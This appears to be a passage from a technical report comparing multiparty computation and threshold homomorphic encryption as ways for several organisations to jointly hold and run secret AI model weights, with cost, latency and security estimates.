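Das and colleagues found real improvements in the cryptography in 49 of the 62 papers, but in all 49 something else had changed too, such as the model, the hardware or the way the team measured performance. So if one paper reports a threefold speedup and the next a twofold one, a reader can't multiply them and expect a system six times faster.

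### The largest models so far

The largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 with PUMA, and 13 billion in 2024 with SIGMA, and that maximum hasn't grown since. The dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) in the 2025 and 2026 papers have 7 or 8 billion weights, while the largest public models have more than a trillion.

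CryptoMoE ran a larger model, with 16.4 billion weights, but that model is a mixture of experts rather than a dense model. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-weight model but encrypts only part of it.

The protocols can handle models with more than 13 billion weights, but larger models have more layers and wider ones, so they need more computation and communication. Tests probably level off around this size because of the resources research groups have, and because it is often easiest to show an improvement on a small model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, finds that most tests stop at the scale of BERT, a family of language models from 2018 with a few hundred million weights at most.

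### What a bigger model would cost

Das and colleagues estimated the cost for larger models by extrapolating from published measurements. They did this separately for each system, keeping the hardware, network and parties used in its measurements.

SIGMA (2024) uses two computing parties with GPUs and a dealer, and its reported times exclude the dealer's work. PUMA (2023) uses three parties on a local network running at 20 gigabits per second. BumbleBee (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two parties with CPUs and combines MPC with homomorphic encryption. The reported times for PUMA and BumbleBee cover the whole computation.

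| System | Weights | Time per token | Traffic per token | Dealer's keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 7–13 billion (measured) | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | 255–419 GB |
| SIGMA | 70 billion (projected) | 115 seconds | 58 GB | 1.4 TB |
| SIGMA | 405 billion (projected) | 6.4 minutes | 188 GB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA | 7 billion (measured) | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | none |
| PUMA | 70 billion (projected) | 27 minutes | 21 GB | none |
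| PUMA | 405 billion (projected) | 2.6 hours | 119 GB | none |
| BumbleBee | 7 billion (measured) | 14 minutes | 5.6 GB | none |
| BumbleBee | 70 billion (projected) | 2.3 hours | 18 GB | none |
| BumbleBee | 405 billion (projected) | 13 hours | 43 GB | none |

An ordinary GPU server produces a token from a 70-billion-weight model in tens of milliseconds. Das and colleagues put the slowdown from multiparty computation at three to five orders of magnitude.

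SIGMA's projections are the best supported, because its developers measured models from 0.124 to 13 billion weights. A curve that Das and colleagues fitted to the three smaller models predicted the time for the largest to within 8%. But models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights are about 5 and 31 times the size of the largest one measured, so a memory limit or some other sudden change could make the projections wrong.

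The projections for PUMA and BumbleBee each rest on one large model and an assumption about how traffic grows with model size. PUMA's projected traffic rises in proportion to the number of weights, and BumbleBee's rises with the square root. The actual growth is probably in between. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers to LLaMA-7B's 32 and represents each token with 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096, so it has about five times as many activations per token. On that basis, PUMA would need about 11 gigabytes of traffic per token at 70 billion weights, and BumbleBee about 28.

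The table may also overstate the work needed for long answers. SIGMA's figures are for processing a whole input text to produce one new token, and PUMA's figure probably includes reprocessing the earlier text. (The "five minutes per token" often quoted for PUMA, including in *From Models to Services*, is even higher.) Caching the results from earlier text would reduce the work for each later token.

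In other ways, the table understates the time needed for joint custody. SIGMA's times exclude generating and delivering the keys. BumbleBee's times are for a system in which one party holds the whole model and the other holds the question. If the weights were split into shares as the activations are, each party would have to multiply its share of the weights by the other's share of the activations. That would take two encrypted products instead of BumbleBee's one, roughly doubling the work in the linear layers.

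### Moving the keys and the data

SIGMA looks by far the fastest only because the dealer does so much of the work beforehand. At 70 billion weights, the keys for a single pass would fill 1.4 terabytes. Sending them over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second link would take 20 minutes, ten times as long as the pass itself. The holders can't reuse the keys, so running passes back to back for a day would use about a petabyte of them.

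The dealer can prepare keys overnight and let the holders store them, which works until requests use up the keys faster than the dealer can replace them. Huang, Maeng and Suh tested this in *Beyond Latency* (2026) with a small image classifier on a simulated long-distance network. The system handled about six images per second while the stored keys lasted, but only 0.4 per second after they ran out, and some jobs waited more than five minutes. With a language model, reading the keys from a slow disk instead of memory cut the rate to 12% of its earlier level, although a set of fast drives would avoid this.

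The other limit is the traffic during the computation itself. Das and colleagues calculate that at 100 megabits per second, a typical home connection, the projected 18 to 58 gigabytes for one token would take 24 to 77 minutes to send. They say no protocol can be faster on such a link. That is true for the protocols in the table, but organisations trusted with a valuable model would surely have better connections. At 10 gigabits per second, the same data takes 14 to 46 seconds. That is still far too slow for a conversation, but the organisations could pay for a faster link.

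### Newer systems

Recent improvements have mostly been modest. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaced SIGMA's separate protocol for each nonlinear step with a common one that needs two key lookups per value. It ran BERT and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than SIGMA, with keys 20% to 24% smaller. If those gains held at 70 billion weights, a pass would take 77 to 93 seconds instead of 115, and its keys would still fill more than a terabyte. By default, FuseFSS lets the servers read the weights, so keeping the weights secret would add work in the linear layers that FuseFSS doesn't reduce.

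Tang and colleagues kept the weights in shares, on GPUs, and made the linear layers smaller. They replaced each large matrix with the product of two thinner ones that gives nearly the same result. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a 4,096 by 512 matrix and a 512 by 4,096 matrix together have 4.2 million. Two multiplications take more rounds of communication than one, so they removed one of the extra rounding steps and sent messages while the next computation was running, which hid most of the added delay. Their three-party version ran up to 33% faster than the same protocol with full-sized matrices.

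Another approach is to use a smaller model when the question is easy. In *SecureRouter*, Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026) kept several BERT models in shares and trained a small network to choose among them without revealing its choice. This roughly halved the average delay. The method saves time only on easy questions, so it doesn't help people who need the largest model.

Newer three-party work hasn't moved to large models either. In *Mosformer*, Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) added protection against parties that break the protocol, but they tested it on BERT and GPT-2.

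*PermLLM* (2024) reports a much faster result, about 3 seconds per token for ChatGLM-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, over a 1-gigabit link with 10 milliseconds of delay. On a slower network it took about 7 seconds. Because it reuses its cache, the time per token stayed the same as the answer grew. It saves most of its time by revealing activations in a shuffled order, which is a serious weakness because Li and colleagues later broke this kind of defence.

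To compare earlier systems fairly, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, checked whether they could reproduce them and then reran representative ones under standard conditions, including long-distance networks. Their results are a better basis for choosing a protocol than the timings in the original papers.

These improvements don't change the projections much. Even if the best gains from FuseFSS, the thinner matrices and the model router multiplied, which they almost certainly wouldn't, the total would be a factor of about four. The gap to ordinary inference is a factor of at least a thousand.

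### What distance does to speed

The holders must finish one layer before starting the next, and every round of communication within a layer adds another wait. The number of rounds per layer therefore matters a great deal when the holders are far apart. Few papers report this number, but Huang and colleagues provide enough information to work it out.

SIGMA and an optimised version of CrypTen, both two-party systems, were compared on the same hardware with simulated networks. CrypTen is older and compares numbers digit by digit. Each system ran BERT-Base, a 12-layer model, on a 128-token input. On a local network with a round-trip delay of 0.02 milliseconds, SIGMA took 1.3 seconds and CrypTen took 5.2. With the same bandwidth but a delay of 70 milliseconds, roughly that between London and New York, SIGMA took 33 seconds and CrypTen took 182.

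Only the delay had changed, so the extra time can be used to estimate the number of waits. SIGMA's extra 31.7 seconds equal about 450 waits of 70 milliseconds, or 38 per layer. CrypTen's extra 177 seconds equal about 210 waits per layer. For BERT-Tiny, which has two layers, the same calculation gives 38 waits per layer for SIGMA and about 230 for CrypTen, so the estimate seems fairly stable.

A wider layer has more numbers to compare, but the holders can compare them all in the same rounds. At these rates, an 80-layer model would need about 3,000 round trips per token with SIGMA's method and 17,000 with CrypTen's. The table gives the time spent waiting for messages, excluding computation and data transfer.

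| Distance between holders | Delay per round | 3,000 rounds | 17,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | 0.02 ms | 0.06 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 50 km | 0.5 ms | 1.5 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Southern California to Seattle | 35 ms | 1.8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| London to New York | 70 ms | 3.5 minutes | 20 minutes |

Tang and colleagues measured the 35 milliseconds. The 50-kilometre figure includes only the time light takes to travel there and back through glass fibre, so a real link would be a little slower. Long texts would add a few more rounds for softmax.

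When the parties are far apart, distance accounts for nearly all of the time a small model takes to run. Putting SIGMA's two parties on opposite sides of the Atlantic made BERT-Base 25 times slower. At 70 billion weights, the rest of the work takes long enough that distance would matter less, at least for now. A SIGMA pass would take about 115 seconds with both parties in one building and 325 seconds with them across the ocean from each other. Each token needs its own pass, so a 100-token answer would take more than three hours in one building and more than nine across the ocean.

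Faster chips will reduce computation time but not network delay. Huang and colleagues note that long-distance delay has fallen only slowly, because signals already travel close to the physical limit. To produce one token per second between London and New York, the holders could make at most 14 round trips for the entire model. With 80 layers, that is one round trip for every five or six layers, but SIGMA needs 38 for each layer.

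Each pass may be able to produce several tokens. Das and colleagues list a private system that uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. If an average pass confirmed four tokens, the transatlantic wait would fall from 3.5 minutes per token to less than a minute. Jobs with a long input and a short answer also suit this kind of system, because the tokens of a prompt go through each layer together and share its rounds of communication. Asking a model whether a contract contains a certain clause might take only one pass.

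Holders in one building are faster than holders in different countries, but they are less independent. A single search warrant or corrupt technician could give access to all their servers. Huang and colleagues doubt anyone can guarantee that the parties are separate when all the servers are in the same place, perhaps under one cloud provider, so they treat long-distance networks as the normal case.

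Putting the holders in the same city is a reasonable compromise. Separate companies could keep their machines 50 kilometres apart, each with its own staff and locks, and network delay would add only a second or two per token with SIGMA's method. This protects against burglars and dishonest employees much better than against the state, since one government could still order every company to hand over its shares. To stop any one government from taking the model, at least some of the holders have to be abroad, and the longer distance will make the model slow.

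### Serving many users at once

The holders can serve many users at once even when each answer is slow. While they wait for a message about one user's question, they can work on someone else's. They can also put many users' values into the same message, so that those users share a single delay.

Huang and colleagues found that processing 128 inputs together on the transatlantic network let SIGMA handle 25 times as many BERT-Base inputs per second, and CrypTen 51 times as many. With this batch size, SIGMA processed 0.75 inputs per second, compared with 0.93 on the local network. Distance made a single input 25 times slower but reduced the full batch's rate by only a fifth.

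Batching makes each user wait longer. At 0.75 inputs per second, a batch of 128 takes nearly three minutes, while a single input takes 33 seconds. This delay doesn't matter to a company sorting a million documents, but it does to someone using a chatbot. A chatbot generates each token from the ones before it, so batching more users together doesn't shorten anyone's answer.

Batching doesn't reduce the data per user either, because every user has different activations and every activation needs its own comparisons. On a 10-gigabit link, SIGMA's projected 58 gigabytes would limit a 70-billion-weight model to one pass every 46 seconds, or about 1,900 tokens a day for all users combined. An ordinary server could produce that many in about a minute. At 400 gigabits per second, the fastest link Huang and colleagues considered, the limit would rise to about 74,000 tokens a day.

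Delivering the dealer's keys limits the system to about 3,100 passes a day, even at 400 gigabits per second, because the 1.4 terabytes of keys for each pass take 28 seconds to arrive. When Huang and colleagues included the overhead of the keys, SIGMA's gain from batching fell from 25-fold to 6.4-fold, and CrypTen became faster, processing 0.28 inputs per second to SIGMA's 0.17. SIGMA is therefore better for a few urgent questions, but CrypTen's older method may be better for a long queue.

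### The price of a million tokens

Nobody in the audit has run a full 70-billion-weight model with complete protection, so there is no good basis for estimating the cost of the computers. The cost of moving the data is easier to estimate, and Huang and colleagues found that it makes up most of the cost of MPC. They use Amazon's price of 2 cents per gigabyte for transfers over a fast private connection.

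At $0.02 per gigabyte, SIGMA's 58 gigabytes would cost $1.16 per token, or about $1.2 million per million tokens. Sending the keys at the same price would add $28 million. PUMA's projected 21 gigabytes would cost $420,000 per million tokens.

A better system could cost much less. If a cache kept PUMA's traffic for each generated token at the 0.22 gigabytes it needed for a prompt token, and a 70-billion-weight model needed five times as much, generating a million tokens would take about 1.1 million gigabytes of traffic, which would cost about $22,000. Holders with their own fibre wouldn't pay by the gigabyte, but they would have to build or lease the line.

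Companies sell a million tokens from ordinary models of this size for a few dollars or less. Even the $22,000 estimate is thousands of times higher, and it excludes the cost of computers. That is too expensive for a public chatbot, but it could be worth paying for some uses, such as a few hundred tokens of advice from a model that several governments would otherwise refuse to share.

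## Homomorphic encryption with a divided key

Multiparty computation is slow over long distances because the holders have to exchange messages thousands of times per token. With fully homomorphic encryption, one server does the whole computation on ciphertexts, and the organisations that share the key need to cooperate only to decrypt the result. For holders in London and New York, this would cut the network delay from several minutes per token to about 70 milliseconds.

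But homomorphic encryption requires much more computation. The fastest systems also encrypt only the user's prompt and let the server read the weights, so they don't protect the model from a thief or a government that wants it.

### Computing on ciphertexts

These systems use a scheme called CKKS, after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, the cryptographers who published it in 2017. It hides each number behind a random multiple of a secret key. Suppose the key is 7 and numbers wrap around at one billion. To encrypt 3.7, the developer scales it by 1,000 to get 3,700, picks a random number *a*, say 412,358,906, and computes

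*b* = 3,700 − *a* × 7 + noise

The noise is a small random error. If it is 2, *b* is 113,491,360 on this clock. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). Anyone with the key can compute *b* + *a* × 7, which is 3,702, and divide by 1,000 to get 3.702.

Without the noise, anyone who knew the contents of one ciphertext could solve for the key. CKKS never removes the noise completely, so its results are approximate, but neural networks tolerate small errors.

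A key of 7 is easy to guess, so the real scheme uses polynomials instead of single numbers. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. Polynomials also let one ciphertext carry many numbers, a technique called packing. The developer picks a polynomial whose values at 32,768 special points are the numbers to encrypt, and each number's position is called a slot. Adding two polynomials adds their values at every point, and multiplying them multiplies the values, so one operation on ciphertexts processes 32,768 pairs of numbers at once.

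A linear layer also has to add up products that sit in different slots. The server does this using rotation, which shifts every number along by a chosen number of slots. Suppose the four products are 10, 3, 2 and 12. Rotating them by two slots gives 2, 12, 10, 3, and adding this to the original gives 12, 15, 12, 15. Rotating this sum by one slot and adding again puts the total, 27, in every slot. Adding up 4,096 products this way takes 12 rotations.

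Multiplying a ciphertext by a number the server can read is fairly cheap, because the server just multiplies *a* and *b* by it. Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. With *s* as the key, the product of the hidden values is

(*b*₁ + *a*₁*s*)(*b*₂ + *a*₂*s*) = *b*₁*b*₂ + (*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁)*s* + *a*₁*a*₂*s*²

The product of two ciphertexts has three parts instead of two, and decrypting it requires *s*², the square of the key *s*. The server turns the product back into an ordinary ciphertext using an evaluation key, which is an encryption of *s*² that the owner of *s* publishes in advance. This is called key switching. Rotations also need key switching, because they rearrange the key along with the numbers. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, rank rotations and products of two ciphertexts as the most computationally demanding operations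 after bootstrapping.

### Running out of multiplications

Bootstrapping is necessary because a ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. To multiply the encrypted 3.7 by 3, the server scales the 3 by 1,000 as well and multiplies both parts of the ciphertext by 3,000. The result decrypts to 11,106,000, which is 1,000 times too large, so the server divides both parts by 1,000. The ciphertext now decrypts to 11,106, which represents 11.106. The division also lowers the point at which numbers wrap around from a billion to a million, which leaves room for fewer further multiplications.

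Multiplying by 3 again would give about 33 million before the division, which doesn't fit on a clock of one million. The ciphertext has run out of "levels", each of which allows one more multiplication. Starting with a much larger clock would give more levels, but for polynomials of a given length, it would also make the encryption easier to break.

Bootstrapping restores the levels without decrypting anything. After the division, the example ciphertext is *a* = 76,718 and *b* = 474,080, so *b* + *a* × 7 is 1,011,106. On a clock of one million, the extra million disappears. If the server goes back to a clock of one billion, it has room to multiply again, but the extra million stays, so the ciphertext encrypts the wrong number.

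The server therefore has to remove an unknown multiple of a million from a value it can't read. It does this with a sine wave that repeats every million, so 11,106 and 1,011,106 give the same result. Near zero a sine wave is almost a straight line, so the result is close to proportional to the original value. The server approximates the wave with a polynomial, which takes only additions and multiplications but uses up many of the levels it has just restored.

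*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one bootstrap took 18.8 milliseconds on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, and 11.5 milliseconds on eight. A language model needs bootstraps in every layer, so much of the design work in these systems goes into reducing their number.

### Nonlinear steps without comparisons

CKKS has no direct way to compare two numbers, so most systems replace each nonlinear step with a single polynomial that is accurate over the whole range of likely inputs. A wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial, which uses more levels. A few extreme activations can therefore slow down the whole model.

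Park and colleagues found inputs to normalisation as large as 2,244 in Llama-2-7B. These extreme values appear mainly when the model first processes certain tokens, so the researchers put a few fixed tokens in front of every prompt, which reduced the maximum to 7.65. They also rotated the model's internal coordinates, which spreads a large value over many positions. For example, the list 0, 0, 0, 10 can become 5, 5, 5, 5. They built the rotation into the weights, so the model doesn't need retraining. In simulations with 12 binary places of precision, the model predicted text as well as the original.

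Under joint custody, the developer would have to do this tuning before encrypting the weights, because it requires watching the activations. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that measuring typical inputs doesn't guarantee that every future input will stay in range. An input outside it could produce nonsense, and nobody could look inside the model to see why.

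### Who has the key

In ordinary private inference, the user encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. Kun (2026) writes in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that the computer running the program gets no information about the inputs, outputs or intermediate values, as long as nobody has broken the cryptography.

Encrypting the weights limits who can safely hold the key, because in standard CKKS the server can multiply an encrypted weight by an encrypted activation only if both are encrypted under the same key. If each user had the key, any user who obtained the encrypted weights could read them. If the developer had it, the developer could decrypt the weights, and so could anyone who stole the key or obtained it by court order. Encryption would then protect the weights from the cloud company but not from the developer's staff or government.

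The alternative is threshold decryption. Suppose holder A has 2 and holder B has 5, which add up to the key, 7. To decrypt the ciphertext in which *a* = 76,718 and *b* = 474,080, A computes 76,718 × 2 = 153,436 and B computes 76,718 × 5 = 383,590. Adding both results to *b* gives 1,011,106, which is 11,106 on the clock, and nobody has rebuilt the key. Each holder also has to add fresh noise to its result, because otherwise anyone could divide 153,436 by 76,718 and learn A's share.

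The holders can create the key jointly, each choosing its own share, so that the full key never exists in one place. They must also produce the evaluation keys together, which takes a separate multiparty computation, but only once. They can use Shamir's scheme for the key too.

Homomorphic encryption with a key shared among several organisations still assumes that they don't collude, because any group that reaches the threshold can rebuild the key and decrypt the weights. Park and colleagues list this assumption as a drawback of MPC that homomorphic encryption avoids, but that is true only when one user has the whole key.

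The holders' job does become much easier. The key's 65,536 entries, each −1, 0 or 1, fit in 16 kilobytes, and even a share made of full-sized random numbers would take only about 14 megabytes. A key holder doesn't need a data centre and could keep its share in a locked device in its own country. But a thief can also copy 16 kilobytes much faster than the terabytes of shares that an MPC holder stores for a large model. To get the model, the thief would need enough key shares and a copy of the encrypted weights from the server.

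The holders could also refresh a ciphertext together instead of bootstrapping it. They would hide the encrypted value with a random mask, decrypt the masked value together, encrypt it again and remove the mask. This takes a round of messages instead of a long computation. Between holders in the same city, the round trip would take much less time than the 18.8 milliseconds of a bootstrap on one H100. Across the Atlantic, it would save time only if the holders refreshed many ciphertexts at once.

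### Decrypting the wrong thing

The key holders can't see what is inside a ciphertext before they decrypt it, so a dishonest server could send them an encrypted piece of the weights and call it an answer. Decrypting it would reveal part of the model, even if every holder followed the protocol.

Belfort, a company that sells encrypted computing, describes a milder form of this problem in its *Current limitations*. Its server could run a different model from the one the user asked for and return the result as a valid ciphertext. When the user holds the key, this produces a wrong answer, but under joint custody it could lead to the loss of the weights.

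One safeguard is for each key holder to repeat the computation and check that it gets the same ciphertext. Anyone can do this without the secret key if every step is deterministic, but it multiplies the amount of computation by the number of holders who check. The holders could also require the server to prove mathematically that it did the work correctly, which would add a great deal of computation.

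A more ambitious idea would remove the key holders. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, describes a method called diamond iO, which runs a computation under homomorphic encryption and lets the server decrypt the result only if it came from running the computation correctly. No group of people could then decrypt the weights, even if they all agreed to. Buterin calls the method's running time "planetary", which is shorter than the "galactic" running time of earlier methods but still infeasible.

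Even a correct answer can reveal the key if the holders release it carelessly. Suppose someone has the ciphertext from the example and learns that it decrypts to exactly 11,106. Subtracting *b*, which is 474,080, gives 537,026 on the clock. Dividing that by *a*, which is 76,718, gives 7, the secret key. This works because the exact result includes the noise that was supposed to prevent the calculation.

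Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described this attack on CKKS in 2021. It usually doesn't matter when users decrypt their own answers and keep them private, but it matters a lot when a group of key holders decrypts answers for the public, as it would under joint custody. The usual defence is to add more noise before releasing a result, which makes the result somewhat less precise. Releasing only the chosen token, instead of all the scores, would also help.

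With a joint key, users' prompts would have to be encrypted under the same key as the weights, so the holders could collude to read the prompts. A shared key also lets the server process several users' data in one ciphertext, which reduces the computation per user. Lim and colleagues call a shared key a strong assumption for ordinary services, where each user should have a separate key, but under joint custody everyone would share a key anyway.

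### What the fastest systems protect

In November 2026 Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on encrypted prompts. It uses eight B200s, a newer data-centre GPU than the H100. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then generates about two tokens per second. Belfort gives a more precise figure of 1.7.

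The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are public, so there is no need for Bel-0 to hide them. The other recent systems also let the server read the weights. Fan and colleagues say outright that their system, Themis, doesn't protect the weights. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, treat the model as secret only from the user.

The table compares systems that run Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The GPU timings in the first results column are for prompts with 128 encrypted tokens, the longest that Bel-0 accepts.

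| System | GPUs | Reading the prompt | Each further token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | eight H100s | 295 seconds | – |
| Cerium | eight B200s | 134 seconds | – |
| Themis | one H100 | 366 seconds | – |
| TurboFHE | one H100 | 94.5 seconds | – |
| TurboFHE | eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | – |
| TurboFHE | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds | – |
| Cachemir | GPU | – | under 100 seconds |
| Seoul National University and CryptoLab, January 2026 | eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds | 33 seconds |
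| Seoul National University and CryptoLab, March 2026 | eight RTX 5090s | 15 seconds | 1 second |
| Bel-0, November 2026 | eight B200s | under 5 seconds | about 0.6 seconds |

TurboFHE looks almost 12 times faster than Cerium on eight H100s, but the two systems use different methods for the encrypted arithmetic. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's method on both, TurboFHE was at most 1.24 times faster. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from better algorithms rather than TurboFHE's way of dividing the work among GPUs.

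Park and colleagues produced the results in the rows for Seoul National University and the company CryptoLab. In January they encrypted only the last 128 tokens of a 4,096-token input, and the server processed the rest unencrypted. They timed one layer, multiplied by 32 and left out the step that chooses the next token. By March they had reduced the time per token from 33 seconds to one second. Better GPUs explain only a little of this reduction, since a bootstrap takes 33.5 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 and 19 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, according to You and colleagues.

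The March result casts doubt on two of Belfort's claims. In De Poorter's announcement, Belfort's chief technology officer calls Bel-0 the first to pass one token per second. But slides Park and colleagues presented at FHE.org eight months earlier list one second per token on consumer GPUs. That time is rounded to the nearest second, so Bel-0 may well have been the first to clearly exceed one token per second. The claim that Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes is harder to defend, because it is only about twice as fast as the system in the slides.

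Anyone can try Bel-0, which is a more convincing achievement than Belfort's further claim that it is the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) had already run GPT-2 on encrypted queries, and Cornami (2025) had announced the deployment of an encrypted language model with another company, DESILO.

Belfort's preview limits a prompt and its answer to 513 tokens together, doesn't allow follow-up questions, and serves one user at a time. Each secret key needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys on the server. To avoid storing a set for every user, Belfort gave all users of the preview the same secret key and published the seed that generates it. Anyone who intercepts a prompt can therefore decrypt it, and Belfort tells people to use only test data.

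Bel-0 is also far slower than ordinary inference. To generate a token, a GPU has to read all the weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so one H100 could produce up to about 200 tokens per second for one user. Bel-0 uses eight newer GPUs and is still more than 100 times slower, or about 1,000 times slower per GPU.

Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $357 per million. Companies sell the output of unencrypted models this small for well under a dollar per million tokens. With MPC, moving the data for a 70-billion-weight model could cost $22,000 per million tokens or more, though that model is almost nine times larger and the MPC system keeps the weights in shares.

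### Encrypting the weights too

If the weights were encrypted as well, every product in a linear layer would be a product of two ciphertexts. LLaMA-7B has about 6.5 billion weights in its linear layers, so with 32,768 in each ciphertext, generating one token would take about 200,000 such products. At a tenth of a millisecond each, they would take 20 seconds on one GPU. The server could save time by adding up many three-part results and doing one key switch on the total, which Lim and colleagues call lazy relinearisation. But it would lose some of its best shortcuts, such as the fast routines for readable weight matrices that Park and colleagues use. They describe both the operations and the algorithms for two encrypted matrices as needing much more computation.

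Storage would grow even more. The largest ciphertexts in You et al. use a modulus of about 1,400 bits and take up about 23 megabytes each, or 700 bytes per packed weight. If the server used the weights only at the lowest level that allows a multiplication, a modulus of about 100 bits might be enough, or 50 bytes per weight. An 8-billion-weight model would therefore need between 400 gigabytes and 5.6 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes unencrypted. The developer could halve the encrypted size by storing a short seed instead of the random half of each ciphertext.

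At 50 bytes per weight, the model would fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s, although the evaluation keys and activations would also need space there. At 700 bytes it wouldn't fit, so the server would have to load the weights from outside the GPUs for every token. That would take about 11 seconds over eight of the 63-gigabyte-per-second links that You and colleagues list.

Memory is already a problem with readable weights. Before multiplying a weight by a ciphertext, the server has to convert it into a polynomial, and the converted weights take up far more memory than the originals. Fan and colleagues found that this conversion was the main bottleneck in the linear layers of an earlier design. To save memory, Park and colleagues store a compact version and rearrange it during the computation. Encrypted weights, like secret shares, can't be compressed in this way.

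Hiding the weights would also rule out processing most of the prompt unencrypted. Unencrypted attention keys and values would expose the weights, just as other unencrypted activations do, so all stored keys and values would have to stay encrypted, even for a public document. In the January tests, attention took 1.5 of the 2.7 seconds per layer even though most of the stored keys and values were unencrypted.

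Existing systems also generally assume that the user's device looks up each token's row in the embedding table and encrypts the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, that table contains about half a billion weights. Under joint custody, the device would not be allowed to hold them, so the server would have to do the lookup under encryption.

The only measurement with encrypted weights comes from a demonstration called *fhe-llm-demo*. Its model represents each token with 16 numbers, has a vocabulary of 65 tokens and has memorised the answers to 20 questions. Every multiplication on the server is between two ciphertexts. The server took 50 seconds to produce the answer "milk" to a question about what cows drink, and it had to load a 1.97-gigabyte record of the computation.

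These 50 seconds are a poor guide to the speed of a large model. The computation multiplies ciphertexts only a few dozen times, so much of the time probably went into loading and setting up the job. The demonstration also leaves 31,744 of the 32,768 slots empty, while a large model could fill nearly all of them. It confirms that encrypted weights work in practice, but the client who asks the question has the secret key and the embedding table. The demonstration therefore protects a model's owner from a cloud company but doesn't divide control among several organisations.

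A full-sized test would be worth doing. If encrypting the weights made Bel-0 ten times slower, it would take about six seconds per token. SIGMA, the fastest of the MPC systems compared earlier, takes 23 seconds for a model of similar size, although on different hardware. Homomorphic encryption's advantage would be even larger if the holders were on different continents. If encryption made Bel-0 100 times slower, however, it would be slower than SIGMA with holders in the same building. No published measurement shows which slowdown is more realistic.

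### Ciphertexts that a thief can keep

Anyone who copies the encrypted weights can keep them and wait for better ways to break the encryption. Changing the key later doesn't protect that copy, which is still encrypted under the old key.

The security of CKKS depends on the difficulty of a problem called ring learning with errors. An attacker sees many pairs like the *a* and *b* in the example and has to find the key despite the noise. The problem is about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions. The "ring" refers to the polynomials, which give the lattice extra structure. That structure makes the scheme much more compact, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

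On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal Claude model had found. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially with problem size, so longer keys add less protection than cryptographers had hoped.

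The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the attack that month in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The group found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing messages, but it expects the attack to improve. On December 3, NIST, which publishes the standards, said it remained confident in them.

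These assurances don't automatically extend to CKKS. It uses a different kind of structured lattice from the two standards, and its modulus is much larger, at more than 1,700 bits with the evaluation keys included, compared with 12 bits for ML-KEM. Whether the new algorithm works against CKKS depends on those details. Until cryptographers settle the question, it would be unwise to rely on CKKS to keep stored weights secret for decades.

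Dividing the key doesn't protect against this kind of attack, because the attacker calculates the key from the published evaluation keys or the ciphertexts and doesn't need any of the shares.

Secret-shared weights are safer in this respect, because no future algorithm or quantum computer can recover them from fewer shares than the threshold. But if the developer sends the shares over the internet with ordinary encryption, an eavesdropper could record all of them and decrypt them years later. Delivering them on physical disks would avoid this.

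How much the difference matters depends on why the weights are secret. A company that wants to protect its lead over competitors may need secrecy for only a few years, because newer models will soon overtake the stolen one. A model that can help someone design a biological weapon will be just as dangerous when the thief finally decrypts it.

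## Who holds the shares, and when they might combine them

How well secret sharing protects the weights depends on how many organisations would have to pool their shares and on what might lead them to do it.

### Secrecy and availability

With *n* holders and a threshold of *k*, the collusion assumption is that no person, company or government gets *k* shares. It has to hold for as long as the weights matter, because a share stolen this year can still be combined with one stolen five years from now.

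Unlike two-of-two sharing, two-of-three sharing still works if one holder is lost. But it weakens secrecy, because a thief can target any of three pairs of holders instead of just one.

In general, the weights stay secret if up to *k* − 1 shares leak and stay recoverable if up to *n* − *k* shares are lost. These two numbers add up to *n* − 1, so for a fixed *n*, tolerating one more leak means tolerating one fewer loss.

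Running the model can take more holders than recovering its weights. Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, explain why this happens in Shamir's scheme. Shares are points on a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of holders needed to recover the weights. When holders multiply their shares of a weight by their shares of an activation, they get points on a polynomial of twice that degree, which takes 2*k* − 1 points to determine. If *k* is two, any two holders could steal the weights, but multiplying takes three, so a power cut at one holder stops a three-holder system.

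Beaver triples avoid this, because *k* holders are enough to open a masked value. Someone then has to supply the triples.

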